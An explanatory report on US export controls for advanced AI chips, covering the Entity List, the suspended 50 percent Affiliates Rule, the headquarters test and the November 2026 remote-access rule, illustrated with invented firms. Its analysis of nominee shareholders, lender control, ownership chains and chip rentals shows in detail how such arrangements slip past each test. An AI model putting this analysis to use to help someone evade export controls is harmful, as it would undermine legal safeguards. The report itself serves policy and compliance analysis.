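# Opaque Partnerships and Access to Export-Controlled AI Chips and Know-How

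## What do export controls on AI chips restrict, and what makes a partnership opaque?

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. For decades they mostly covered weapons and the materials and parts used to make them. Since October 2022 the United States has also applied them, mainly against China, to the chips that train and run large AI models, and to the machines and know-how (the technical knowledge needed to design, make or run a product) used to produce those chips.

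A company that cannot openly buy an export-controlled chip may still benefit from one through another firm, such as a joint venture, subsidiary, borrower, or cloud provider. Outsiders sometimes cannot tell who is behind that firm. Whether the arrangement is illegal, and whether anyone would notice it, depends on how the controls work.

### How a control works

The United States controls chip exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the President regulate trade in "dual-use" items, which have both civilian uses and military, terrorist or police uses (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover shipments out of the United States, "reexports" from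 one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, so a chip remains subject to the rules after its first sale.

An exporter has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* (2017). Any of these facts can make a licence necessary.

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its use. Each sensitive product has a number on the Commerce Control List, and a country chart shows where that number needs a licence. The list includes AI chips above set performance levels and servers containing them, usually called advanced computing items. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also keeps an Entity List of named organisations, including the Chinese company Huawei, to which exports need a licence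 that BIS usually refuses. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates a further rule for advanced computing items: exporting them to a company requires a licence if the company or its ultimate parent has its head office in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the Export Administration Regulations, which includes China). According to BIS guidance, even simple consumer goods can need a licence if they support a prohibited purpose.

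Shipping a server full of Nvidia chips to Germany does not by itself require a licence. The seller needs one if the buyer is the German subsidiary of a Beijing company, but not if the buyer is a German hospital, unless the seller knows that the hospital plans to pass the server on.

A licence is written permission for a particular transaction. When BIS reviews an application under a "presumption of denial", the applicant expects a refusal from the start, and some lawyers cited by the Congressional Research Service consider this an effective ban. Under "case-by-case" review, the outcome is open.

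Sellers can establish two of the four facts themselves, by measuring the chip and reading the address. For the recipient and the use, they depend on what the buyer tells them or what they can find out. An unclear partner makes those two facts harder to establish.

### Why chips, and why chips made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) most recently gave its reasons for the controls in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The agency argues that large amounts of computing power can train and run AI models that help with weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (The text uses "Super Intelligence" instead of the earlier "artificial intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order prescribes the new term for all AI.) The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) adds an economic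 aim of preserving the American lead in chips and AI while slowing China's progress.

These aims call for different rules. A government concerned only with military uses could restrict sales to military buyers, but one that wants to hold back a whole industry must also restrict ordinary companies, such as shopping sites. American officials say the two kinds of buyer are hard to separate because of China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which puts commercial technology to military use. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), Jennifer Tang and Gabrielle Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argue that it remains unclear whether the controls should cap Chinese capability, slow it, or shape the conditions in which it grows.

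Export controls also cover know-how, because a country that can make its own chips doesn't need to buy them. China has had a national plan to build a leading semiconductor industry since 2014. American rules therefore restrict chip-design software, manufacturing equipment and the associated technology, and some also restrict what people can do. In October 2022, BIS told American citizens and firms that they needed a licence for any activity supporting the production of advanced chips in China, even if no American product was involved.

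Nvidia is an American company, but factories in Taiwan make its most advanced chips, and a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia never touches American soil. The foreign direct product rule can extend American export controls to these chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or a major piece of equipment in a plant, that is itself the direct product of such technology. American tools in a factory can therefore bring its output under American law. Not every such chip needs a licence, because the requirement also depends on the destination, recipient and use.

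BIS widened this rule in 2020 to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei with American equipment, and has widened it several times since. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traced the expansion in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. One version, issued in December 2024 for chipmaking machines, covers foreign equipment containing any American-origin chip, and BIS counts a chip as American if American machines made it. CSIS concluded that practically every chip in the world is American by that definition.

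Even with this legal reach, the United States still needs foreign help. CSIS found that no allied government has a meaningful equivalent of the rule, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the lithography machines needed for the most advanced AI chips. If a seller abroad ignores the American rule, its own government may have no law against the sale.

### The policy since 2022

The current controls date from 7 October 2022, when BIS issued restrictions on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment that CSIS describes as a reversal of nearly thirty years of trade policy. Nvidia responded with chips for the Chinese market that fell just below the limits. The A800 was an A100 with the link between chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 was a newer chip, the H100, with its link also slowed. BIS later judged that such chips trained AI models almost as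 well as the originals. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to train its R1 model, whose release in early 2025 contributed to a one-day fall of 3.1 percent in the Nasdaq index.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule used total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's raw computing power, and performance density, so slowing the link no longer avoided the controls. It also introduced the headquarters test, which took effect that November.

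On 15 January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers. The United States and 18 partners would have been able to buy chips freely, most other countries would have had quotas of computing power, and China, Russia and North Korea would have faced a presumption of denial. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took eighteen months. Until then, buyers in Singapore or Malaysia could import advanced chips without a licence, provided that neither they nor the intended users were headquartered in China.

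Policy towards China itself loosened in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, for export from the United States to users in China and Macau. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment. The total computing power of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total supplied to American customers. But BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia faces a stricter standard than its head office in Shanghai.

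The United States approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures relayed by Head Topics in *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. These figures count approvals, not deliveries. The journalist Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December.

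In its latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a high risk of diversion there, and for the first time introduced an explicit control on foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, according to Morrison Foerster's client briefing, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Congress may go further. Eastland reported that leaders of both chambers had agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence act, one of which would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least eighteen months.

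### Four questions about a partnership

An opaque partnership is a business arrangement in which suppliers, banks and licensing officers cannot readily tell who owns it, who makes the decisions, or who benefits. A company can benefit from a chip by using it or by learning how to build, run or copy it.

The examples all use two invented companies. Orrin develops AI models and has its head office in a country under a US arms embargo, so nobody may send it advanced chips without a licence. Pellam buys American chips and runs data centres in a country where no such requirement applies.

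Suppose that a holding company owns Pellam's shares, an investment fund owns the holding company, and most of the fund's money came from Orrin. A supplier who checks the company register finds the holding company and stops there. Orrin is Pellam's beneficial owner, the party that ultimately owns the business or takes its profits, but the register doesn't name it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote an Affiliates Rule to extend list restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. BIS suspended the rule in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), and the suspension now runs through 10 January 2027.

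Orrin could also control Pellam without owning any of it. If Orrin lent the money for Pellam's buildings, the loan agreement could let it approve the yearly budget and pick the finance director. Someone who checked only ownership would find no link between the two and would be wrong about who runs Pellam.

Or suppose Pellam's owners are local and make their own decisions, and Orrin is only a customer that rents most of Pellam's chips by the hour through a reseller. This is remote access, in which Orrin gets the computing power but never receives a chip. Tang and Tran observed that rented computing blurs the line between owning hardware and using it, which strains rules that governments built around shipments. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Chinese companies in the mid-2020s could not lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them in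 neighbouring countries.

In the last case, Orrin gets no chips. Pellam's engineers have learned from their American supplier how to lay out, connect and cool a very large cluster. Pellam and Orrin open a joint office, where their engineers work side by side for two years. When it closes, Orrin's staff leave knowing how to build such a cluster. Know-how can also transfer in an outright sale. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, and the Congressional Research Service notes reports that research teams and design capabilities went with it. BIS did not put Honor on the Entity List, and Honor resumed licensing technology from American and other foreign firms.

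A company can be open about one of these questions and not another. Pellam, for example, might name every individual shareholder but none of its customers. US licensing rules have been moving towards covering all four questions. Applicants for an H200 licence under the January 2026 rule must list remote users whose ultimate parent is in China or one of seven other places. They must also verify that a cloud provider will not hand over model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to anyone undisclosed. The November 2026 rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to check their customers for direct or indirect ownership *or control*. Both rules cover know-how least, and deal more closely with the models trained on the chips than with the knowledge engineers retain.

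### Smuggling, disclosed ventures and lawful secrecy

Smuggling differs from an opaque partnership, though the two can overlap. A smuggler hides the cargo or falsifies the papers, so an accurate invoice would expose the scheme. In March 2026, according to Head Topics, American prosecutors charged three people associated with the California server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. A court has yet to test the charges. In an opaque partnership, every document may be true. Pellam did order the chips, they are in its building, and it pays its electricity bill, but the papers don't mention Orrin.

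A partnership with unclear owners can be a route for diversion, the movement of a lawfully exported item to an unauthorised user or use. American officials suspect something of the kind at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company faces allegations that it helped to provide restricted chips to China.

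At the other end are ventures whose partners have disclosed their ownership, management and purposes to a regulator. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has run a scheme for such recipients since 2007. According to its *Validated End User Program FAQs*, a company that passes a review by several agencies and accepts continuing obligations can receive specified items without a new licence each time. The Chinese plants of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix were in the scheme until BIS removed them with effect from the end of 2025. The plants' ownership and products were known, and the disagreement was over what they should be allowed to receive. Disclosure does not guarantee a good decision. The Congressional Research Service points out that AMEC, a leading Chinese maker of chip equipment, stayed in the scheme until December 2024 and bought dual-use goods through it.

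Many partnerships are opaque for reasons unrelated to export law. Investors from several countries may put a holding company in another country to avoid paying tax on the same profit twice. A wealthy family may keep its name off a register for fear of kidnappers. A manufacturer may conceal its partner until the product is on sale so that a rival cannot move first. BIS allows for this concern about rivals in its own work. Companies commenting on the November 2026 rule may mark trade secrets as confidential, and BIS publishes a version of their comments without them.

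Investigating opaque partnerships also burdens people who have done nothing wrong. To catch a customer who splits one large computing job among many small accounts, Tang and Tran explained, a cloud provider would probably have to compare usage, payment and identity data across accounts, including those of university researchers and start-ups. Some members of their working group thought the intrusion could stay small, since a sensible threshold would affect only very large and expensive clusters. The November rule sets its threshold by aggregate TPP, the summed computing power of many chips. If a foreign data centre cannot or will not give enough information about its customers, National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, the exporter has a "red flag", a warning sign that it must resolve before it ships. The exporter must find out why the information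 is missing, even though the reason may be lawful.

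## Which tests of ownership and control does the law apply, and what do they miss?

A seller may need to know whether its customer is a restricted party, meaning a person or company that may not receive a controlled item without a licence. The seller can check whether the customer is on the Entity List. The Affiliates Rule, now suspended, adds a test of share ownership, and advanced computing items are also subject to a headquarters test. Some companies pass all three tests even though a restricted firm runs them.

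### The named list

BIS created the Entity List in February 1997 to deal with nuclear proliferation and has since widened its purposes. The Affiliates Rule, BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), describes the listing process. A committee of officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, adds an organisation by majority vote and can remove it only by unanimous vote. To add an organisation, the committee must have reasonable cause to believe, from "specific and articulable facts", that the organisation has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so.

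A listing applies to the named organisation and to any part of it in the same country that is not "legally distinct", such as a branch trading under another name. A subsidiary that is a legally separate company falls outside the listing, even if the listed firm owns every share, unless BIS lists the subsidiary too. Before the Affiliates Rule, offices abroad also fell outside the listing. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, a law firm's summary of BIS's answers to exporters, quotes the example of a listed Chinese company with a sales office in Malaysia. The listing did not restrict sales to that office unless BIS had listed it separately or the seller had information that the goods were for the Chinese company.

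When BIS (2023) listed the Chinese chip designer Shanghai Biren Technology in October 2023, it named the company's subsidiaries one by one, including Beijing Biren Technology Development and Guangzhou Biren Integrated Circuit. Supplying any of these companies then required a licence for every item under the EAR, with a presumption of denial. Kharon, a firm that researches company ownership, later found that Biren had founded two more subsidiaries after BIS published the notice, Shanghai Biren Semiconductor Technology and Shanghai Aoyan Technology. Corporate records listed chip design as part of both companies' business, but neither faced any American restriction a year and a half after Biren's listing. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of language models, set up a wholly owned subsidiary about five weeks after its own listing. The subsidiary had 450 million yuan (about $63 million) in paid-in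 capital and shared some leaders with Zhipu.

This is evidence only that the subsidiaries had an opportunity to help Biren obtain American technology. Kharon wrote that they "could be positioned to help" their parent do so, and companies found subsidiaries for many reasons. Shipping advanced AI chips to the subsidiaries still required a licence, as it does for any buyer in China. For other goods under the EAR, they needed a licence only where any other unlisted Chinese buyer would, while Biren needed one even for ordinary goods.

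When a listed firm creates a new subsidiary, BIS can list that company too. BIS wrote in 2025 that it had often done this, with substantial effort, and that listed firms could still create more companies. When it listed Megaspeed in November 2026, it also had to name six affiliated companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

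Diplomacy can also delay a listing that officials have already approved. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that an interagency panel had approved adding the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than a hundred other Chinese firms to the US blacklist. The Trump administration held the additions back to avoid friction with Beijing, so an exporter who checked the list that month would not have found those firms on it.

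### The 50 percent test

The Affiliates Rule brings a foreign company under the list's restrictions when one or more listed organisations together own at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly. BIS took the threshold from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers American financial sanctions. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) treats a company as blocked if blocked persons together own at least half of it, even if the company itself is not on a list. BIS reasoned that exporters who already did this calculation for sanctions could also do it for export controls.

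Suppose BIS has put Orrin, the AI developer from the earlier invented example, on the Entity List, along with Tarn, another firm from the same country. Pellam, the data-centre company abroad, is not on any list.

If Orrin owns 30 percent of Pellam and Tarn owns 20 percent, the Affiliates Rule applies to Pellam, because the exporter adds up the stakes of all listed owners and a total of exactly 50 percent is enough. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) uses the same figures, and BIS's example reaches the same result with stakes of 35 and 15 percent. BIS's example does not require the two owners to act together.

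Pellam is subject to the licence terms of whichever owner faces the stricter ones. Suppose Orrin needs a licence for everything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial, while Tarn needs one only for items on the Commerce Control List, with case-by-case review. Orrin's terms then apply to Pellam, and they would still apply if the stakes were reversed, with Orrin holding 20 percent and Tarn 30.

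Ownership through a chain is less intuitive. Suppose that Orrin owns half of a holding company, Halden, and Halden owns half of Pellam. Multiplying the two shares gives Orrin an economic interest of 25 percent in Pellam, well short of half. But exporters do not multiply under this rule. They go down the chain one company at a time:

1. Orrin is on the list and owns half of Halden, so the restrictions extend to Halden.
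2. Halden, now restricted, counts as a listed owner would. It owns half of Pellam, so the restrictions extend to Pellam.

The Treasury treats an identical chain the same way in its answer to that question, which Miller & Chevalier's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule* reprints. If Pellam owned half of another company, the restrictions would extend to that company too, though Orrin's economic interest in it would be only 12.5 percent.

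The same method can exempt a much larger interest. If Orrin owned 49 percent of Halden, and Halden owned all of Pellam, Orrin's economic interest in Pellam would be 49 percent. But Halden would fall just short of the threshold, so none of its shares in Pellam would count, and neither company would be restricted. A 25 percent interest can therefore trigger the rule when a 49 percent interest does not. This is easier to defend if owning half of a company is treated as a proxy for the power to direct it, because someone who directs Halden can use all of Halden's shares.

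In the last case, Orrin owns 49 percent of Pellam directly, and a local company owns the other 51. The shareholders' agreement lets Orrin veto the budget and fill two of the five board seats. The rule does not apply to Pellam. BIS said in its answers to exporters that the rule does not cover companies that listed parties control but own less than half of. Those ties are still a red flag, so a seller has to look further before it ships. The committee can also add Pellam to the list by name if it has specific facts, but neither step is automatic.

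BIS said it tested ownership alone because testing control would be difficult in practice, according to Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025). This is a fair reason, since a shareholding is a number, while control may depend on a loan contract or side letter that outsiders never see. But shareholdings can also be hard to establish. BIS itself referred to "opaque ownership structures" and poor ownership data in some jurisdictions, and it holds exporters strictly liable, so a seller can be penalised without having known who the owners were. American law has also tested control before. OFAC's 2014 guidance mentions that some sanctions programmes, such as those on Cuba and Sudan at the time, blocked companies on the basis of ownership or control. When BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, it invited comments on whether the 50 percent threshold should be lower.

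The rule applies only to foreign companies that a listed firm owns. It does not cover a listed firm's unlisted parent or a sister company that the same parent holds separately. American companies are exempt even if a listed firm owns them outright.

Within those limits, the rule would cover many companies. WireScreen (2025), which sells data on Chinese companies, counted about 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List and more than 20,000 further entities that the rule would add. BIS expected the rule to produce only a couple of hundred extra licence applications a year. Both figures can be right if most of the affiliates buy nothing that would need a licence, or if suppliers would drop them as customers rather than apply for one.

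### Why BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule

The rule was in force only from 29 September to 9 November 2025. On 30 October the United States and China reached a trade truce at a summit in Busan, South Korea. The United States agreed to suspend the rule in exchange for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earths, metals needed to make magnets and electronics (Mondaq, *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*, 2026). China also agreed to issue general export licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, according to National Law Review (2025).

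BIS's suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025) removed every change that the Affiliates Rule had made and scheduled them all to return automatically on 10 November 2026. On 24 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two governments had extended the truce, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end of the suspension to 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason for the extension in that notice, but mentioned that it has yet to consider the public comments on the rule, which it is keeping for later rulemaking.

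When BIS issued the rule, it and four other departments had concluded that the "legally distinct" standard did not adequately protect national security. Six weeks later BIS went back to that standard. Lawyers explain the suspension as a trade for rare earths, which is hard to doubt, since neither suspension notice withdraws the earlier conclusion and the timing follows the truce exactly. The same wish to avoid friction with Beijing held up the hundred-odd listings that the interagency panel had approved.

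Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) stresses that BIS has not repealed the rule and can reinstate it without further notice. The law firm also advises that exporters must still resolve unknown ownership percentages (BIS's Red Flag 29) during the suspension. That advice is hard to reconcile with the 2025 notice, because Red Flag 29 was one of the changes BIS suspended.

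In early December 2026 the truce was strained but still held. Martin reported for Bloomberg, in *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*, that the United States had just announced new 20 percent tariffs on Chinese goods, which could double if trade talks collapsed. Several American agencies had also warned companies that the business climate in China was worsening. President Xi Jinping was due to attend the G20 summit in Miami later that month. The 50 percent test returns in January unless the governments extend the truce again or BIS changes the rule.

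### The headquarters test

The headquarters test applies only to advanced computing items, and BIS did not suspend it in the truce. It depends only on where a customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, not on lists or ownership percentages. If an unlisted Chinese firm wholly owns a data-centre company in Europe, even a newly founded one, the first two tests do not cover that company, but the headquarters test still requires a licence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) advises exporters to check the ultimate parent's headquarters as well as the end user's location and the immediate customer's headquarters.

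The result is less certain when ownership is shared. Suppose Pellam has its own head office outside the embargoed countries. In the first arrangement, Orrin holds 30 percent, Tarn holds 20 percent, and a local family company holds the other half. No company from the embargoed country has a majority, and the largest owner is local, so Pellam's ultimate parent is probably not Orrin or Tarn.

Suppose that small investors hold the rest of both Halden and Pellam in the chain. Orrin is then the largest owner at the top, and a careful exporter would treat it as the ultimate parent. But the BIS guidance on this test gives no percentage and no method for a company with two equal owners. If a single local company held the other half of Halden, the guidance would not settle which of the two owners was the parent.

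In the last arrangement the local company has 51 percent, so on a count of shares Pellam's parent is local, whatever Orrin can veto.

| Who owns Pellam | Named list | 50 percent test (suspended) | Headquarters test (advanced computing items only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orrin 30 percent, Tarn 20, local company 50 | Not restricted | Restricted | Probably not restricted |
| Orrin owns half of Halden, which owns half of Pellam | Not restricted | Restricted | Unclear |
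| Orrin 49 percent with veto and board seats, local company 51 | Not restricted | Not restricted, but a red flag | Probably not restricted |
| An unlisted Chinese firm owns all of Pellam | Not restricted | Not restricted | Restricted |

### A year of doubt about whether the test applied

For about a year, many exporters were unsure whether BIS still enforced the headquarters test. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part of the test covering the more powerful class of chips to another section of the regulations and made it part of a new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, exporters had to work out whether it would still enforce the older test, which was now in the same section. Crowell & Moring (2026) described uncertainty across the trade.

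Doubt about whether the headquarters test still applied mattered most in places like Malaysia, where local firms could import the best chips without a licence. If the test had lapsed, the overseas unit of a Chinese company could do the same there.

Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters reported that an unsigned paper circulating in Washington in late May 2026 argued that "the floodgates have quietly opened". On Sunday, 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security published guidance stating that exporters had needed a licence for these customers all along, in every destination outside the United States. The Bureau reasoned that the headquarters test was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so a promise not to enforce that rule's new requirements had not affected it.

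BIS has the stronger legal argument because, by its account, the May 2025 policy concerned new requirements and this one dated from 2023. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) found that trade lawyers also saw the guidance as more a clarification than a new restriction. China's Ministry of Commerce still accused the United States of abusing export controls. But BIS had left the question open for a year, and it wrote in its guidance that exporters had been asking about it. *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (Tech Times, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap.

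It is much less clear how many chips went to overseas units of Chinese companies that year. An unnamed chip-industry source told Freifeld and Potkin that the number was in the hundreds of thousands. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said that Chinese companies had been buying them, "very likely at scale". Neither published sales records. An Nvidia official replied that the company could not have shipped such chips, because the Commerce Department had imposed a licence requirement on it by letter. That reply covers only Nvidia's own sales, and a letter to Nvidia would not obviously bind a server maker that buys its chips and sells finished machines. AMD, the other large American supplier, did not immediately respond to the reporters.

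If BIS is right, any sale of this kind without a licence broke the law, even if the seller honestly believed otherwise. The guidance refers exporters to the procedure for disclosing their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig took as a possible sign of closer enforcement. Until further notice, BIS has allowed bona fide data-centre operators to keep using, storing and servicing the chips already delivered.

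BIS later claimed that the 2023 wording had also covered rented computing power from the beginning. National Law Review called this regulatory "prestidigitation".

### Arrangements that escape all three tests

The clearest gap in the tests is control without ownership. Examples are the 49 percent holder with a veto and the lender whose loan agreement lets it approve Pellam's budget. An exporter could apply all three tests correctly and still not detect the lender.

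When nominee shareholders hold shares in their own names on someone else's behalf, the Affiliates Rule may be adequate, but a seller can lack the evidence to apply it. Suppose three local businessmen hold all of Pellam's shares for Orrin under a private agreement. The rule's words "directly or indirectly" may well cover Orrin's interest, so Pellam could legally be a restricted party, but a seller who checks the share register would find only the three businessmen's names.

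Openly named owners can also go uncounted. If five state investment funds from Orrin's country each own 12 percent of Pellam, they own 60 percent together, but the Affiliates Rule counts none of it unless the funds are listed or are at least half owned by listed firms. The result under the headquarters test depends on whether five funds backed by one government count as an "ultimate parent company", and the May 2026 guidance does not cover that case. Honor likewise stayed off the Entity List after Huawei sold it to a government consortium.

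A company can also change its result under the headquarters test by moving its head office from Beijing to a third country. Registering its top holding company there would not be enough on its own, since the test concerns the head office and many companies register far from where they work. The guidance has no criteria for identifying the headquarters of a company whose board meets in the new country while its founders and most of its engineers remain in China.

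BIS can act in such cases without relying on an ownership test. General Prohibition 10 forbids dealing in an item when the seller knows, or has reason to know, that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. According to ArentFox Schiff's summary of a BIS answer to exporters, this applies to any company acting as an agent, front or shell for a listed firm, whatever share the listed firm owns. BIS can also list a company by name, whoever owns it. Both measures require evidence about the hidden party, which a well-concealed arrangement is likely to hide from the seller and perhaps from BIS.

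The November 2026 rule reduced the problem partly by relying less on ownership. Its new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries applies to local buyers whether or not anyone can trace their owners. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule excludes buyers with a head office or ultimate parent in the United States, subject to reporting, so the headquarters test now also exempts some buyers in those countries. BIS also restored earlier licence requirements for several other groups of countries. Unlike the Affiliates Rule, the November rule also requires checks on who controls a data centre's customers. A hidden owner can still matter as much as before in countries that these licence requirements don't cover, though National Law Review points out that the rule includes a procedure for adding destinations.

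## How can a restricted company use advanced chips without buying them?

A restricted company can rent advanced chips in another country, running its programs on them from its own offices and downloading the results. The named list, the 50 percent test and the headquarters test apply to the company that receives a chip, and a renter never receives one. Until November 2026, many lawyers and cloud companies believed that American export law did not restrict such rentals.

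### Paying for chips that someone else owns

A large customer may want more chips than any data-centre company has to spare, and the data-centre company may lack the money to buy more. The customer can then pay for the chips while the data-centre company owns them. Suppose Pellam, a data-centre company with local owners and a head office outside the embargoed countries, wants to install 200 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. At an invented price of $300,000 a server, it needs $60 million and has $6 million.

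Orrin signs a four-year contract to rent 150 of the servers and pays $24 million of the rent in advance. Nobody owns or uses any chips yet, but Orrin already makes some of the decisions because the contract specifies which chips Pellam must install, how many, and by what date.

Orrin then lends Pellam the other $30 million, with the servers as collateral. If Pellam stops repaying, Orrin can have them sold to recover its money. Loan agreements often restrict the borrower, so Pellam might need Orrin's consent to sell or move the servers, borrow elsewhere or replace its managers. Orrin has now supplied $54 million of the $60 million without owning any shares in Pellam.

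Pellam orders the servers in its own name, and the invoice is accurate. Pellam owns the servers, subject to Orrin's security interest. A supplier who checks the company register finds local shareholders and nothing in the ownership that would prevent the sale.

Once the servers are running, Pellam's technicians look after the power, cooling and locks. Orrin's engineers connect over a network, load their data, train a model and download a copy. Pellam still owns the servers and can switch them off, but Orrin decides what three-quarters of them compute. Pellam deducts the monthly rent from the advance. Later, the companies may offset rent against loan repayments, so little money passes between them.

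If Pellam defaulted, Orrin could not take the chips without a licence, so it would have to find an eligible buyer. The security is probably more useful to Orrin as bargaining power. Tang and Tran point out that cloud providers already meter their customers' use and can in principle cut off access in real time, but Pellam would hesitate to cut off the company that holds its debt.

Prepayment and lending against equipment are ordinary ways to pay for a data centre. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, includes advice for lenders and for firms that sponsor securities backed by data centres. Pellam and Orrin could disclose everything to the supplier, but the arrangement becomes opaque if the loan comes through an investment fund and the rental through a reseller, so that outsiders cannot connect either one with Orrin. The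 best-documented example involves Megaspeed and the Chinese company Alibaba. Megaspeed sells computing power to Chinese companies from chips in Southeast Asia, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

### Why renting looked lawful

In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS reasoned that export controls apply to goods, software and technology, and that a company renting out computing power sends its customer none of these. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the conclusion: "The service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR". BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took a similar view of software on an American server, provided that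 foreign users could run the program without downloading it or receiving controlled technology.

Cloud companies built their compliance systems on this understanding for nearly twenty years, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The October 2023 rule that introduced the headquarters test did not obviously change that understanding. The test applied to chips "for an entity" with its head office in China, but the rule did not expressly include computing power sold as a service (National Law Review, 2026). The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited such services through its controls on AI models, but BIS never enforced it.

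Chinese companies were already renting computing capacity on a large scale by January 2025. That month, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese firms. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand all became top-ten importers of AI chips. Rentals explain only part of these imports, since some of the chips were probably diverted to China, as National Law Review acknowledges.

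Members of Congress understood the law the same way. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to extend the controls to remote access and told colleagues that "physical export controls" did not apply to such access.

### What section 744.24 requires

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had resisted new rules on foreign access until the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed. The announcement in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with drafting the rule. WilmerHale took this as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue it.

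The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. A company now needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced computing items if it has knowledge that they will go to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to customers covered by the headquarters test. The rental triggers the requirement, but the licence is for the shipment of chips. On that wording, if Pellam already rents Orrin more than the threshold, shipping Pellam another server requires a licence even if a local hospital will be its only user.

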